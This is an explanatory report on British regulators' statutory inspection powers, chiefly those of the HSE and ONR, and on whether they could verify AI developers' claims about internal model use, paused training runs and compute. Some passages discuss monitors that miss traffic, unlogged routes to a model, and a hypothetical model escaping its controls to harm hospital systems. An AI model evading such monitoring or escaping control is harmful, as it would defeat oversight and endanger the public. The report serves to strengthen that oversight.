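# Powers of entry, inspection and seizure in UK regulation, and whether they could verify what AI developers say

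## What AI developers claim and what British authorities can check today

Powers of entry are statutory rights that allow an official to enter premises without the occupier's consent. English common law has required officials to have specific legal authority for this since *Entick v Carrington* (1765). The court held in that case that the King's messengers had trespassed when they searched a writer's house on a minister's warrant, because no law authorised the search. Parliament has given that authority to many regulators. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive can enter workplaces, and those from the Office for Nuclear Regulation can enter nuclear sites and check the operator's account of its nuclear material. The Competition and Markets Authority searches company offices for evidence of cartels. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, and Ofcom, the communications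 regulator, can demand records from technology companies and in some circumstances search their premises.

An official may use each of these powers only for the purposes set by its statute, and no British statute includes checking frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) among those purposes. AI developers, the companies that train these models, make statements about that work to ministers, Parliament and the public. A developer may say that it uses a model only internally and under monitoring, that a training run has stopped, or that a run used a given amount of compute (the calculation that goes into a model). As of late 2026, nobody in Britain has a legal right to check such statements. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. A regulator with inspection powers would need a reason of its own,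 such as a suspected breach of data-protection law, to look at records of that work.

### Three kinds of claim and the evidence for them

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Claims about it concern who or what uses the model, for which tasks, and under what supervision. In October 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). Anyone can confirm that a model has not gone on sale, but outsiders cannot see whether the developer's staff, or its other AI systems, still use it in-house.

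The evidence on that point consists of lists of permissions, access logs showing which accounts called the model and when, alerts from monitoring software, and notes of what reviewers did about those alerts. The developer holds nearly all of it. If the model runs on rented servers, the cloud provider will have some record of activity on the machines, though often not of its content. Checking a claim that monitoring covers all internal use requires records of both the full traffic and the part that the monitor examined, because the monitor's own log will look complete however much it missed. Engineers may also know of routes to the model that no log covers.

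A training run is a continuous computing job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces or changes a model. Claims that a run has paused or ended are now common enough to matter. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, says that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage in the development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The most direct evidence for such a claim would come from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs and records who started each job, on how many machines, and when it ended. Further evidence would come from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) saved during a run. A dated series of checkpoints that stops on the day the developer says the run stopped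 supports the claim.

Evidence that training has stopped on one cluster does not prove that the developer has stopped training the model. Someone can move the last checkpoint to another cluster and continue there, so an inspector would need to know about every cluster the developer uses. A developer that delays "the next stage" could also do a good deal of other training in the meantime, and only people or plans inside the company can show what that stage was to contain. Another firm may also hold some of the evidence. Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled, but that it does not always control models which others host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

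Claims about compute usage are numerical. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a rough total for a run comes from a multiplication:

compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of that peak achieved × running time in seconds

For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak. Chip inventories and purchase invoices help to establish the number of chips and their peak speed, and the scheduler gives the running time. But the fraction of peak achieved comes from the developer's own performance logs, and a developer that reported 20 per cent instead of the true 40 would halve its total. However, outsiders hold more of the evidence for this claim than for the others. Chip sellers, cloud providers, data-centre operators and electricity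 suppliers all keep accounts that a false figure would have to match, wherever the hardware is.

Invoices cannot show what the chips were doing, so they would not be enough to check one disclosure now under discussion in the United States. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel recommended to California's governor that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. To check such a figure, an inspector would have to sort jobs by purpose, and the developer is the one who labels the jobs.

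### The developers present in Britain

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where it was founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and keep London offices with research staff. Newer British firms include Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in London, and two with narrower products: Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Wayve, which builds driving systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists senior policy staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as witnesses for a Commons hearing on 13 October 2026.

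The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as not home to any major AI developers. That is defensible if the test is ownership, since DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet. For an inspector, the location of people and records matters more. A London office gives an inspector premises to enter, engineers to question, and whatever those engineers can open on their screens, which may be much less than the parent company holds.

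### What the AI Security Institute does

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, comes closest of any British body to checking developers. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers test leading models before and after release to try to find out how far a model can help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. AISI's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), an account of the October hearing, puts it under the Cabinet Office, whose permanent secretary gave evidence alongside AISI's director.

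All of this testing depends on the developers' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that its access to new ones lapsed for 17 days in the autumn after the White House asked American developers to hold them back. Even before that, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs in October that the institute does not certify models and cannot stop a release it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, agreed when asked that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

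During the Mythos episode, De Zoete wrote to the committee's chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Access logs could largely settle whether that was true, but AISI had no power to demand them, so Parliament received only the developer's claim, passed on by an official.

More generous access to models would not by itself let British authorities check everything developers claim, because testing a model is different from inspecting the company that made it. A tester sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs, which can show what the model is able to do and how easily its safeguards fail. The outputs do not reliably indicate how many people or automated agents use the model inside the company, whether a training run continued last week, or how many chips the run occupied. Testing also does not establish whether the tested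 model is the one the company uses. To check that, someone would need access to the developer's storage to compare the files, for instance by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights in both places.

AISI reports that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, so its staff probably know more about internal practice than their published tests show. But the companies decide what access to give. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the British framework, and wants a separate statutory regulator to fill it.

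Private assessors have recently gained more access to a developer than model testing alone would give them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had spoken in September of access like an employee's. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) describes more limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that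 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The developer decides whether that happens. Outside evaluators also have an interest in being asked back. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported.

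Parliament can also question developers directly. Before the October hearing, the committee sent the four developers ten questions on matters including AISI's access to models and training data. A select committee can call for witnesses and documents, and a company that misleads it risks public embarrassment. But its formal sanctions are weak (the House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666), and its members hear answers without seeing the underlying logs.

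### The legal tools, from a letter to an interview

British regulators work with a fairly standard set of powers. Their details differ from one statute to another, but the tools themselves recur.

The mildest power is the information notice, a written demand for documents or answers by a set date, which involves no visit. Ignoring it carries a penalty, and knowingly giving false information is usually a criminal offence. A regulator could in principle use a notice to require the scheduler records for a particular cluster and month. The weakness is that the recipient does the searching and the regulator must know what to ask for.

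On an announced visit, officials go to the premises at an agreed time, or after formal notice, and see systems in operation. They can ask an engineer to run a query while they watch, and compare the result with what the company told them in writing. Advance notice gives the company time to find the right staff, but a dishonest company could also use it to hide problems.

A power of entry without a warrant lets an official enter premises without the occupier's agreement. The official shows proof of authority and may then go in, generally at a reasonable hour and for the purposes of the statute. Many such powers exclude private homes. An occupier who obstructs the official usually commits an offence, but this does not itself allow the official to force entry.

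A regulator normally needs a warrant for that. A warrant is a judge's or magistrate's authority for a specified search of named premises. The applicant must give the court evidence, typically showing reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and to think that the relevant documents are on the premises. The applicant must often also show why requesting the documents would fail or lead someone to destroy them. Officials may then arrive unannounced and use reasonable force. Warrants are poorly suited to routine verification, because an inspector who wants to confirm that an apparently honest developer has described its training correctly has no suspicion to put before a judge.

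Once inside, officials may have the power to copy records and to require electronic ones in a form they can read and take away. Copying a log does the owner little harm, but copying a checkpoint is riskier, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

Seizure deprives the owner of the equipment itself, which is a nuisance with a laptop but could stop part of a business if the equipment is servers that hold a live system. Digital storage also mixes relevant and irrelevant material, and sorting it on the spot may take days. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 therefore allows officials who hold certain listed powers to "seize and sift", which means taking the mixed material away, separating it later, and returning what they had no right to keep.

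Legal professional privilege limits all of these tools. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Once litigation is in reasonable prospect, it also protects certain communications with third parties made for the dominant purpose of conducting that litigation. In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), the House of Lords held that a tax inspector could not use a general power to demand documents to obtain privileged ones, because Parliament would have to override the protection expressly or by necessary implication. Emailing an access log to a solicitor does not make it privileged. However, a developer's internal investigation of an incident might well be privileged if lawyers commissioned it with a court case in view, and it could be the clearest account of what went wrong.

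The compelled interview, in which a person must answer an official's questions or commit an offence, is the most intrusive tool, at least for the individual. It could matter a great deal for AI because so much of the evidence needs someone to explain it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, former employees told the Commons committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. A legal duty to answer gives staff a justification for speaking, since a confidentiality clause is no excuse for refusing.

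The law limits how prosecutors can use compelled answers. Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer questions from government inspectors, and prosecutors then used his answers at his criminal trial. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that this made the trial unfair. British statutes now generally prevent the prosecution from relying on a compelled answer against the person who gave it, with exceptions such as a prosecution for lying in the interview. The Court distinguished compelled answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents obtained under a warrant. Scheduler records and checkpoints are material of this kind. If an engineer is compelled to say where a training run continued, the answer might therefore be unusable against the engineer in court but still lead an inspector to the machines.

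## Health and Safety Executive inspectors and entry without a warrant

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, and its inspectors can enter a company's premises without going to court. Their powers come mainly from section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Each inspector carries a document called a warrant, which records their appointment under section 19 of the Act and lists the powers that come with it (HSE, 2022). It is not the kind of warrant that a magistrate issues. The inspector must produce the document on request.

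Under section 20, an inspector needs only a reason to believe that entry is necessary to enforce health and safety law, and does not have to suspect an offence. The power therefore suits routine checks better than a search warrant does.

### What an inspector can do under section 20(2)

Section 20(2) lists thirteen powers, lettered (a) to (m). Under paragraph (a), an inspector may enter at any reasonable time, or at any time if the inspector thinks the situation is or may be dangerous. Paragraph (b) allows the inspector to bring a police constable if there is reasonable cause to expect serious obstruction. The section gives no express power to break in, but anyone who intentionally obstructs an inspector commits an offence. Paragraph (c) allows the inspector to bring equipment and anyone the inspector's enforcing authority has authorised, such as an engineer who understands a machine that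 has failed.

Paragraph (d) is the general power to examine and investigate, and several of the others support it. Paragraph (e) lets the inspector order that the premises, or anything in them, be left undisturbed for as long as is reasonably necessary for the investigation. HSE's guide for inspectors, *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, recommends a written notice with a fixed period whenever the inspector doubts that the company will comply with an informal request. Paragraph (f) covers measurements, photographs and recordings.

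Paragraph (g) lets the inspector take samples of any article or substance on the premises, and of the air in or near them. In practice, HSE divides a sample into three parts. A laboratory analyses one, the inspector holds another in reserve, and the occupier keeps the third so that it can run its own analysis and dispute the official one.

Paragraphs (h) and (i) give stronger powers, but only over an article or substance that appears to have caused danger or to be likely to cause it. Under (h), the inspector can have it dismantled or tested, but can damage it only if necessary. The inspector must first consult suitable people about any dangers in doing so. A person with responsibilities for the premises can ask to be present, and the inspector must agree unless their presence would harm the safety of the State. Under (i), the inspector can take the article or substance away to examine it,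 prevent tampering or keep it as evidence, and must leave a notice that identifies it.

Under paragraph (j), an inspector can require anyone they reasonably believe to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. That person may nominate someone to sit in, but anyone else needs the inspector's permission to attend, so an employer cannot insist on sending a manager or a lawyer. HSE says the paragraph also lets an inspector demand information in writing, which makes it work much like an information notice.

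Paragraph (k) allows inspectors to inspect and copy records that safety law requires a company to keep, and any other documents they need to see for the investigation. It gives no right to seize originals, although HSE allows an inspector to borrow one for copying if the site has no copier. Paragraph (l) requires people to provide facilities and assistance with matters under their control or responsibility. Paragraph (m) confers "any other power which is necessary" for enforcing the law. HSE interprets this broad wording cautiously and accepts that the Act contains no power of search and seizure. An inspector who wants to search premises needs written consent from someone entitled to give it.

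Section 25 adds an emergency power to seize an article or substance and make it harmless, if necessary by destroying it. An inspector may use this power on finding an article or substance that they have reasonable cause to believe is a cause of imminent danger of serious personal injury. The inspector must afterwards write a report on the circumstances and give a copy to a responsible person at the premises.

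Inspectors can use all of these powers only to enforce health and safety law, not to satisfy general curiosity about a business or to help another department that lacks powers of its own. HSE warns its staff that a court may exclude improperly obtained evidence, and that a company could sue for damages over an unjustified use of the powers. It also tells them that each use must be necessary and proportionate, because the powers interfere with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

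Section 20 also bars prosecutors from using a compelled answer as evidence against the person who gave it, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. Inspectors cannot compel anyone to produce documents covered by legal professional privilege. But HSE notes that privilege does not cover incident reports that a company wrote simply because something went wrong, or to stop it happening again, and an inspector can demand copies of these. Privilege would therefore not cover many of the reviews that software engineers write after a failure.

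Since 2020 section 20 has contained a further exception for communications data, which is information about a communication, such as who sent it and when, but not its content. An inspector cannot obtain this data from a telecommunications operator without the operator's consent. The legal definition of an operator includes many companies that run online services, so a cloud provider, or perhaps even an AI developer, could argue that the logs of requests to a model are communications data and that it can withhold them.

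### Evidence from computers and from staff

Most of the evidence about an AI developer is on computers, and HSE's advice on computer evidence is fairly cautious. It treats the information, rather than the machine holding it, as the evidence. In a simple case, the inspector asks the company to print the relevant records and say whether the computer is working properly. If the company is uncooperative, or the inspector needs to prove that someone falsely dated an entry, the inspector can bring a computer expert to examine the machine and extract the data.

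Taking the computer away is a last resort. HSE suggests that in an exceptional case, where a computer holds a large amount of relevant material, the inspector could direct an expert to copy the whole hard drive and take the copy, so that the business loses the machine for as short a time as possible. This advice suits an office computer with its own disk. It is less helpful for a developer whose records sit on thousands of remote machines, because an inspector would need to know which system to query before asking for data to be extracted.

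HSE prefers voluntary interviews to compelled ones, for reasons given in its *Witness statements*. An inspector should first ask a witness for a voluntary statement under section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. If the defence does not object, prosecutors can rely on that statement in court without calling the witness. They can rarely do so with a compelled statement, so the witness normally has to give evidence in person. The inspector should use the power to compel answers when a witness declines to help voluntarily, and must make clear before the first question that they are using it.

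Once an inspector has grounds to suspect someone of an offence, the inspector should stop treating that person as a witness and offer an interview under caution, in which the person can stay silent. HSE's *Order of collecting evidence* notes that prosecutors can use answers from this interview only against the interviewee, or against the company if the interviewee was representing it.

Prosecutors can still use a director's compelled answers against the company. The privilege against self-incrimination belongs to the person who speaks, so a director cannot refuse to answer because the answer would incriminate the company. Inspectors can also approach employees without arranging it through their employer, which gives them much freer access to staff than Apollo Research's assessors have at OpenAI.

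### How often inspectors visit

HSE routinely uses its right of entry. HSE (2026) counted 14,927 proactive inspections in the year to March 2026, against a target of 14,000. The figure is provisional, and HSE runs a separate programme of inspections at major-hazard sites such as chemical works. Most of the proactive inspections (11,764) dealt with established causes of ill health such as noise, asbestos and dust. Of the 5,387 investigations of non-fatal incidents that were due, HSE completed 5,092 within twelve months.

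These statistics do not show how often inspectors had to compel anyone. HSE reminds its staff that they may get what they need voluntarily, and many companies cooperate with an inspector who could compel them. Formal enforcement is less common than inspection. Inspectors issued over 4,400 notices in 2024/25, according to HSE's corporate report. About 3,200 were improvement notices, which require a company to put right a breach, and 1,200 were prohibition notices, which stop an activity that risks serious injury. HSE also completed 246 prosecutions that year. At its annual meeting in July 2026, it reported 250 prosecutions over the previous twelve months, with convictions in 88 per cent of them, according to the law firm Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

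HSE has few inspectors for this work. Stephen Timms (2025), in the written answer *Health and Safety Executive*, told Parliament that it had the equivalent of 899 full-time inspectors on 31 October 2025, including trainees, managers and specialists. Of these, 666 were doing the work of its operational division. They average roughly 22 proactive inspections a year each, on top of investigations. An earlier answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, shows a fall from 1,234 inspectors in 2010/11 to 971 in 2019/20, though the two answers may count inspectors differently. Hazards, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, complains that inspections fell by more than a third in a decade and that the average worker is now unlikely ever to meet an HSE inspector. With so few inspectors, HSE would need a strong reason to take on frontier AI, and probably more money and staff.

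### Whether section 3 covers risks from AI

An inspector may enter only to enforce health and safety law, so the legality of a visit to an AI developer depends on whether that law covers the risks of AI. The law does require a developer, like any other employer, to protect its staff from fire and faulty wiring. An inspector could visit to check this, but that would provide no basis for asking about a training run.

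Section 3 is more promising. It requires every employer to conduct its undertaking so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. The section names no technology or industry. An AI developer is an employer, and building and running models is plainly part of its undertaking. The House of Lords interpreted "undertaking" broadly in *R v Associated Octel* (1996), holding that a chemical company's undertaking could include repair work by an outside contractor.

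The leading case on the meaning of "risk" in section 3 is *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). The museum had failed to maintain the cooling towers of its air-conditioning system properly, and they contained the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that "risk" has its ordinary meaning of a possibility of danger, and that the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had come into contact with the bacteria. It rejected the museum's argument that there was no offence unless the bacteria had escaped into the air where passers-by could inhale them.

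This reasoning carries over to AI quite well. Suppose a developer uses a model in-house that can break into hospital computer systems, and its controls on the model are poor. If the model escaped those controls, patients could be hurt. On the Science Museum approach, an inspector would not have to wait for that to happen before acting. Once prosecutors prove that a risk existed, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to show that it did everything reasonably practicable, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Chargot* (2008). This gives the developer a strong reason to keep good records and produce them.

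Later decisions have set a limit on how remote a danger can be. In *R v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps, fallen and later died. The court held that a risk must be real rather than fanciful or hypothetical. Experts agree that Legionella makes people ill, but they disagree about how likely an AI model is to cause physical harm, and a developer would call its own experts to argue that the danger was speculative. Test results for the particular model would help an inspector much more than general warnings about AI.

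Section 3 also covers only risks to health and safety. A model that commits fraud, leaks personal data or spreads propaganda may do great damage without creating such a risk. Section 3 may be hard to apply when customers misuse a model, too. If a terrorist used a public chatbot to help make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own undertaking, had exposed people to danger. This would be harder to argue about a model that the developer itself was running.

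On the wording of the Act, an inspector with good evidence that a particular model poses a physical danger could probably enter the developer's premises lawfully. No court appears to have decided the point. An inspector who only wanted to confirm a public statement about compute would have no right to enter, unless the answer was relevant to a risk to someone's health or safety.

### The obstacles to a visit

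The local council, rather than HSE, would usually be the right body to visit an AI developer. HSE shares enforcement of the 1974 Act with other authorities, including the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has parallel powers on nuclear sites. The Health and Safety (Enforcing Authority) Regulations 1998 make local councils responsible for premises where the main activity is office work, and HSE's guidance on applying them lists producing computer software as an office activity. In London, the authority for a typical AI office is therefore the borough council. Council inspectors have the same section 20 powers as HSE's, but they spend much of their time on shops, restaurants and warehouses.

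The council and HSE can get around this by agreeing to transfer responsibility for particular premises. Where the correct authority is uncertain, they can agree which of them should act or ask the Secretary of State to decide. HSE's *Appendix*, an alphabetical guide to who enforces where, lists both laboratories and "data storage warehousing" under HSE, so a data centre would probably fall to HSE even if the developer's office did not. A council would have a good claim to an AI company whose staff sit at desks and write software, even if the company calls itself a lab. HSE also has sole responsibility for enforcing the duties of those who design and supply equipment for use at work, even on premises where a council enforces everything else. That could give it a reason to visit a developer whose model controls factory machinery.

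HSE's own priorities are a further obstacle. HSE does not try to enforce section 3 against every risk to the public, which would take it into hospitals, care homes, roads and sports grounds. *Priorities for enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2003, revised 2015) leaves many risks to regulators with more specific powers. In health care, for example, HSE and councils will not generally investigate an incident that arose from poor clinical judgement. The policy does not clearly weigh against action on frontier AI, because no specialist regulator exists to take the case, but it makes it easy for HSE to decline unfamiliar work.

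HSE's published position on AI suggests that it would. HSE says it regulates AI where it affects health and safety in workplaces where HSE enforces the law, and in the design and supply of workplace machinery and products. It expects companies to carry out a risk assessment for such uses. The statement also mentions AI that affects HSE's "role to protect people and places", which is broad enough to include section 3. However, HSE's plans for 2026/27 are about uses of AI in industry. They include guidance on how existing law applies, work on pesticide sprayers that use AI to identify targets, and research on whether operators at hazardous sites rely too much on AI. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE survey of about 250 cases of AI that has the same emphasis, with categories such as equipment maintenance and the monitoring of workers. Minutes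 of HSE's January 2026 board meeting record that companies must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI.

The wording of the 1974 Act is also a problem, because several of the powers apply only to an "article" or a "substance". The Act defines a substance as something solid, liquid or gaseous, which rules out model weights. It has no general definition of an article, but its definition of an "article for use at work" covers machinery, equipment and their components. A server is clearly an article, but a court would probably not call the weights stored on it an article, because they are information that someone can copy to another machine and delete from the first.

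An inspector's lawyer could argue that a server holding a dangerous model is itself a dangerous article, like a factory robot with faulty control software. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a robot injures people directly and a server would do so only through other systems. Even if a court accepted the argument, seizing the server or destroying it under section 25 would achieve little, because every other copy of the weights would remain intact. A prohibition notice might work better, since it applies to activities and could in principle require a company to stop using a model.

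Logs are easier to classify, because English courts have long treated electronic records as documents, and HSE's guide has a section on documents from computers. The weights might also count as a document, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. Someone has to run the model to find out how it behaves, which is more like testing an article than copying a document. Without a clear power to test software, the inspector would have to combine the general powers of examination and assistance, and a developer could challenge that in court. Sampling a training run would raise the same problem.

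### An unannounced visit to a London AI office

In this hypothetical case, a developer has research staff in a London office and keeps its models on servers elsewhere. Tests suggest that one model, used only in-house, could disable hospital equipment. The company says that forty people have access and that monitoring software checks everything the model does. An inspector from the borough council arrives without notice on a Tuesday morning to find out whether the company is exposing the public to risk. The table shows the likely result of using each power.

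| Paragraph of section 20(2) | What the inspector could obtain | What the inspector could not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Entry | Access to the office during working hours, or at night if there may be danger | Access to the remote servers, which would need a separate visit |
| (b) Constable | Police support, if there is reason to expect serious obstruction | An express right to break in |
| (c) Experts and equipment | AI specialists, including AISI researchers if the council authorises them | Passwords, or any way into the systems without help from staff |
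| (d) Examination | A close look at how the monitoring works | A general audit of claims unconnected with health or safety |
| (e) Leaving undisturbed | An order that stops staff wiping laptops or servers in the office | A clear right to freeze logs held elsewhere |
| (f) Measurements and recordings | Photographs of screens, and power readings from any hardware in the building | Direct readings from remote chips |
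| (g) Samples | A sample of physical equipment, which would be of little use here | Probably not a copy of the weights |
| (h) Dismantling and testing | Tests on a local server that appears likely to cause danger | A clear right to run the model |
| (i) Taking possession | The same server, for examination or as evidence | Control of other copies of the model |
| (j) Answers | Signed answers about who uses the model and what the monitoring misses | Evidence that prosecutors could use against the person answering |
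| (k) Documents | Copies of access logs, risk assessments and ordinary incident reports | Privileged documents, or originals to keep |
| (l) Assistance | An engineer who logs in and runs searches while the inspector watches | Help with systems over which the London staff have no control or responsibility |
| (m) Other necessary powers | In an exceptional case, a copy of a hard drive | A general search of the office |

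The inspector would learn most by using (j), (k) and (l) together. The inspector could ask an engineer in private to name every route by which staff or software can reach the model, and then to open the log for each. If sixty accounts appeared in the logs, the company's figure of forty would need an explanation. Specialists brought under (c) could suggest searches and would notice if the engineer chose a misleading date range. Whether the company had to open records stored abroad would depend on how much control its London staff had over them.

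Physical powers would achieve much less, because little in the building is dangerous in itself. An inspector at a chemical plant can take away a sample of a hazardous substance, but taking a laptop from this office would not stop the model running in the data centre.

Section 28 of the Act also restricts the disclosure of information obtained under section 20, and mentions trade secrets in particular. Inspectors may use the information for their own functions and in legal proceedings, or pass it on with the consent of the person who supplied it or of someone responsible for the premises. If the logs showed that the company had misled Parliament about who used the model, but revealed no breach of safety law, the inspector would have no general right to tell MPs.

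## Office for Nuclear Regulation inspectors and the checking of declared material

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety and security at Britain's nuclear sites and checks the operators' accounts of their nuclear material. Its inspectors know much more about a site before they arrive than an HSE inspector usually does, because section 1 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from operating a nuclear installation without a site licence. The Energy Act 2013 makes ONR responsible for enforcing this rule. Each licence goes to a named company for a particular site, so ONR already knows who is running a reactor and where it is.

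Every licence carries 36 standard conditions on matters such as staff training, operating limits, maintenance, record-keeping and leaks of radioactive material. Many require the operator to make adequate arrangements without prescribing the details, so the operator writes its own rules and ONR holds it to them. The most important document is the safety case, which sets out the operator's argument and evidence that the plant is safe.

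Licensing also gives the operator a reason to produce evidence. The operator needs ONR's agreement before it can take certain steps, so withholding data would mainly delay its own plans. At Hartlepool power station, for example, the graphite in the reactor cores loses weight as it ages. ONR examined an updated safety case on this problem before it let the operator run the reactors for longer, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

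### The nominated site inspector

Every licensed site has a nominated site inspector, who is ONR's main point of contact with the operator and with the public at local meetings. One inspector may cover several sites if the risks are low, while a large site may have additional inspectors for particular facilities. The nominated inspector coordinates the year's inspection plan and briefs visiting specialists. Separate lead inspectors handle security and safeguards. ONR's *General inspection guide*, last revised in August 2026, sets no minimum frequency for compliance inspections. Managers decide how many each site needs based on its hazards and record.

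Inspectors usually start preparing a month or two before a visit. They read the relevant part of the safety case, earlier inspection records and incident reports, then agree an agenda with the operator. The guide advises against sharing the questions themselves. A visit typically lasts between half a day and a few days, and inspectors check only a sample of the evidence. They should also consider setting aside about half a day to walk around the plant, watch a shift handover and talk to workers. They can meet safety representatives without managers in the room.

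ONR announces most inspections so that the right people and records are available. It may also inspect any site unannounced, sometimes outside working hours. The inspector leaves these visits out of the plan that the operator sees, and ONR keeps them hidden from the operator in its database until the inspection is complete and a manager has approved the record.

At the end of a planned inspection, the inspector gives a rating of green, amber or red. Green means no formal action, amber means ONR will seek improvement, and red means it will demand improvement. The operator can submit contrary evidence, ideally by the next day. It can later correct factual errors in the report, but cannot use this to reopen the inspector's judgement. ONR publishes summaries of most inspections, though not those on security. Inspectors keep official notebooks in permanent ink, with no blank lines or missing pages,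 because a court may need to rely on them.

ONR advises its inspectors to take away as few documents as possible. They should normally write down the evidence they need, with the document's reference and version number, and leave the document with the operator. If they take it, ONR becomes responsible for keeping it safe and may seem to have accepted everything in it. An inspector of AI developers would have even more reason to leave a model's weights with the developer.

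Some of these inspections are very close to verifying a claim. In a system-based inspection, the team picks one system, such as a reactor's cooling, and checks whether the operator maintains and runs it as the safety case describes. ONR assesses separately whether the safety case itself is right. An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way, with one team checking whether a developer's monitoring worked as the company had described, and specialists deciding whether that kind of monitoring was good enough.

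### Powers under Schedule 8

An ONR inspector's legal powers come mainly from Schedule 8 to the Energy Act. ONR appoints each inspector by a written instrument, and the inspector has only the powers it grants. The instrument may grant a power in full, or only to a limited extent or for limited purposes, and ONR can vary it later. Under Part 1 of the Schedule, an inspector must produce the instrument if asked.

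Inspectors may enter any premises that they have reason to believe it is necessary to enter for the purposes of nuclear regulation. These could include a licensed site, a supplier's office or even a ship outside British waters. The permitted hours are the same as under section 20 of the 1974 Act, except that Schedule 8 also allows entry at any time if delay "would or might be prejudicial" to nuclear security. An inspector who suspects that someone is copying plans of a site's defences can therefore enter at night. AI inspectors would benefit from a similar rule, because an employee can delete logs overnight.

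Private homes have more protection than under section 20. Except in a dangerous situation, the inspector needs a warrant from a magistrate, who must be satisfied that issuing it is reasonable. There must also be reasonable grounds to believe either that a breach is occurring there or that the occupier has refused or will refuse entry. A refusal can therefore be enough without any suspicion of a breach, so inspectors can use the warrant for verification. This could matter for AI engineers who work from home on company laptops.

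The powers to bring companions and equipment, take samples and order that premises be left undisturbed closely follow section 20. The power to dismantle, test or take away an article or substance is wider. Like an HSE inspector, an ONR inspector can use it on a dangerous item, but an ONR inspector can also use it when doing so is desirable for nuclear security, which would cover a faulty alarm that has not put anyone in danger.

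Schedule 8 is clearer than section 20 about computers. It defines a document as information recorded in any form, and lets the inspector demand electronic records in a legible form. The inspector can also require access to any computer used in connection with a relevant document, inspect it and check how it operates. If an account of nuclear material came from a database, the inspector could find out whether the database was dropping entries. For AI, this wording would cover scheduler records and the machines that produced them. It would probably also cover model weights, which would avoid the argument about whether they are an "article".

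The rules on compelled answers and legal professional privilege are almost the same as those for HSE inspectors. Anyone who defies an inspector's requirement, or tries to stop another person from answering, can go to prison for up to two years.

An inspector can also issue an improvement notice for a breach of a licence condition or of the safeguards regulations. A prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury, so inaccurate accounts of nuclear material would not justify one by themselves. The operator can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise.

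### Staff and reform

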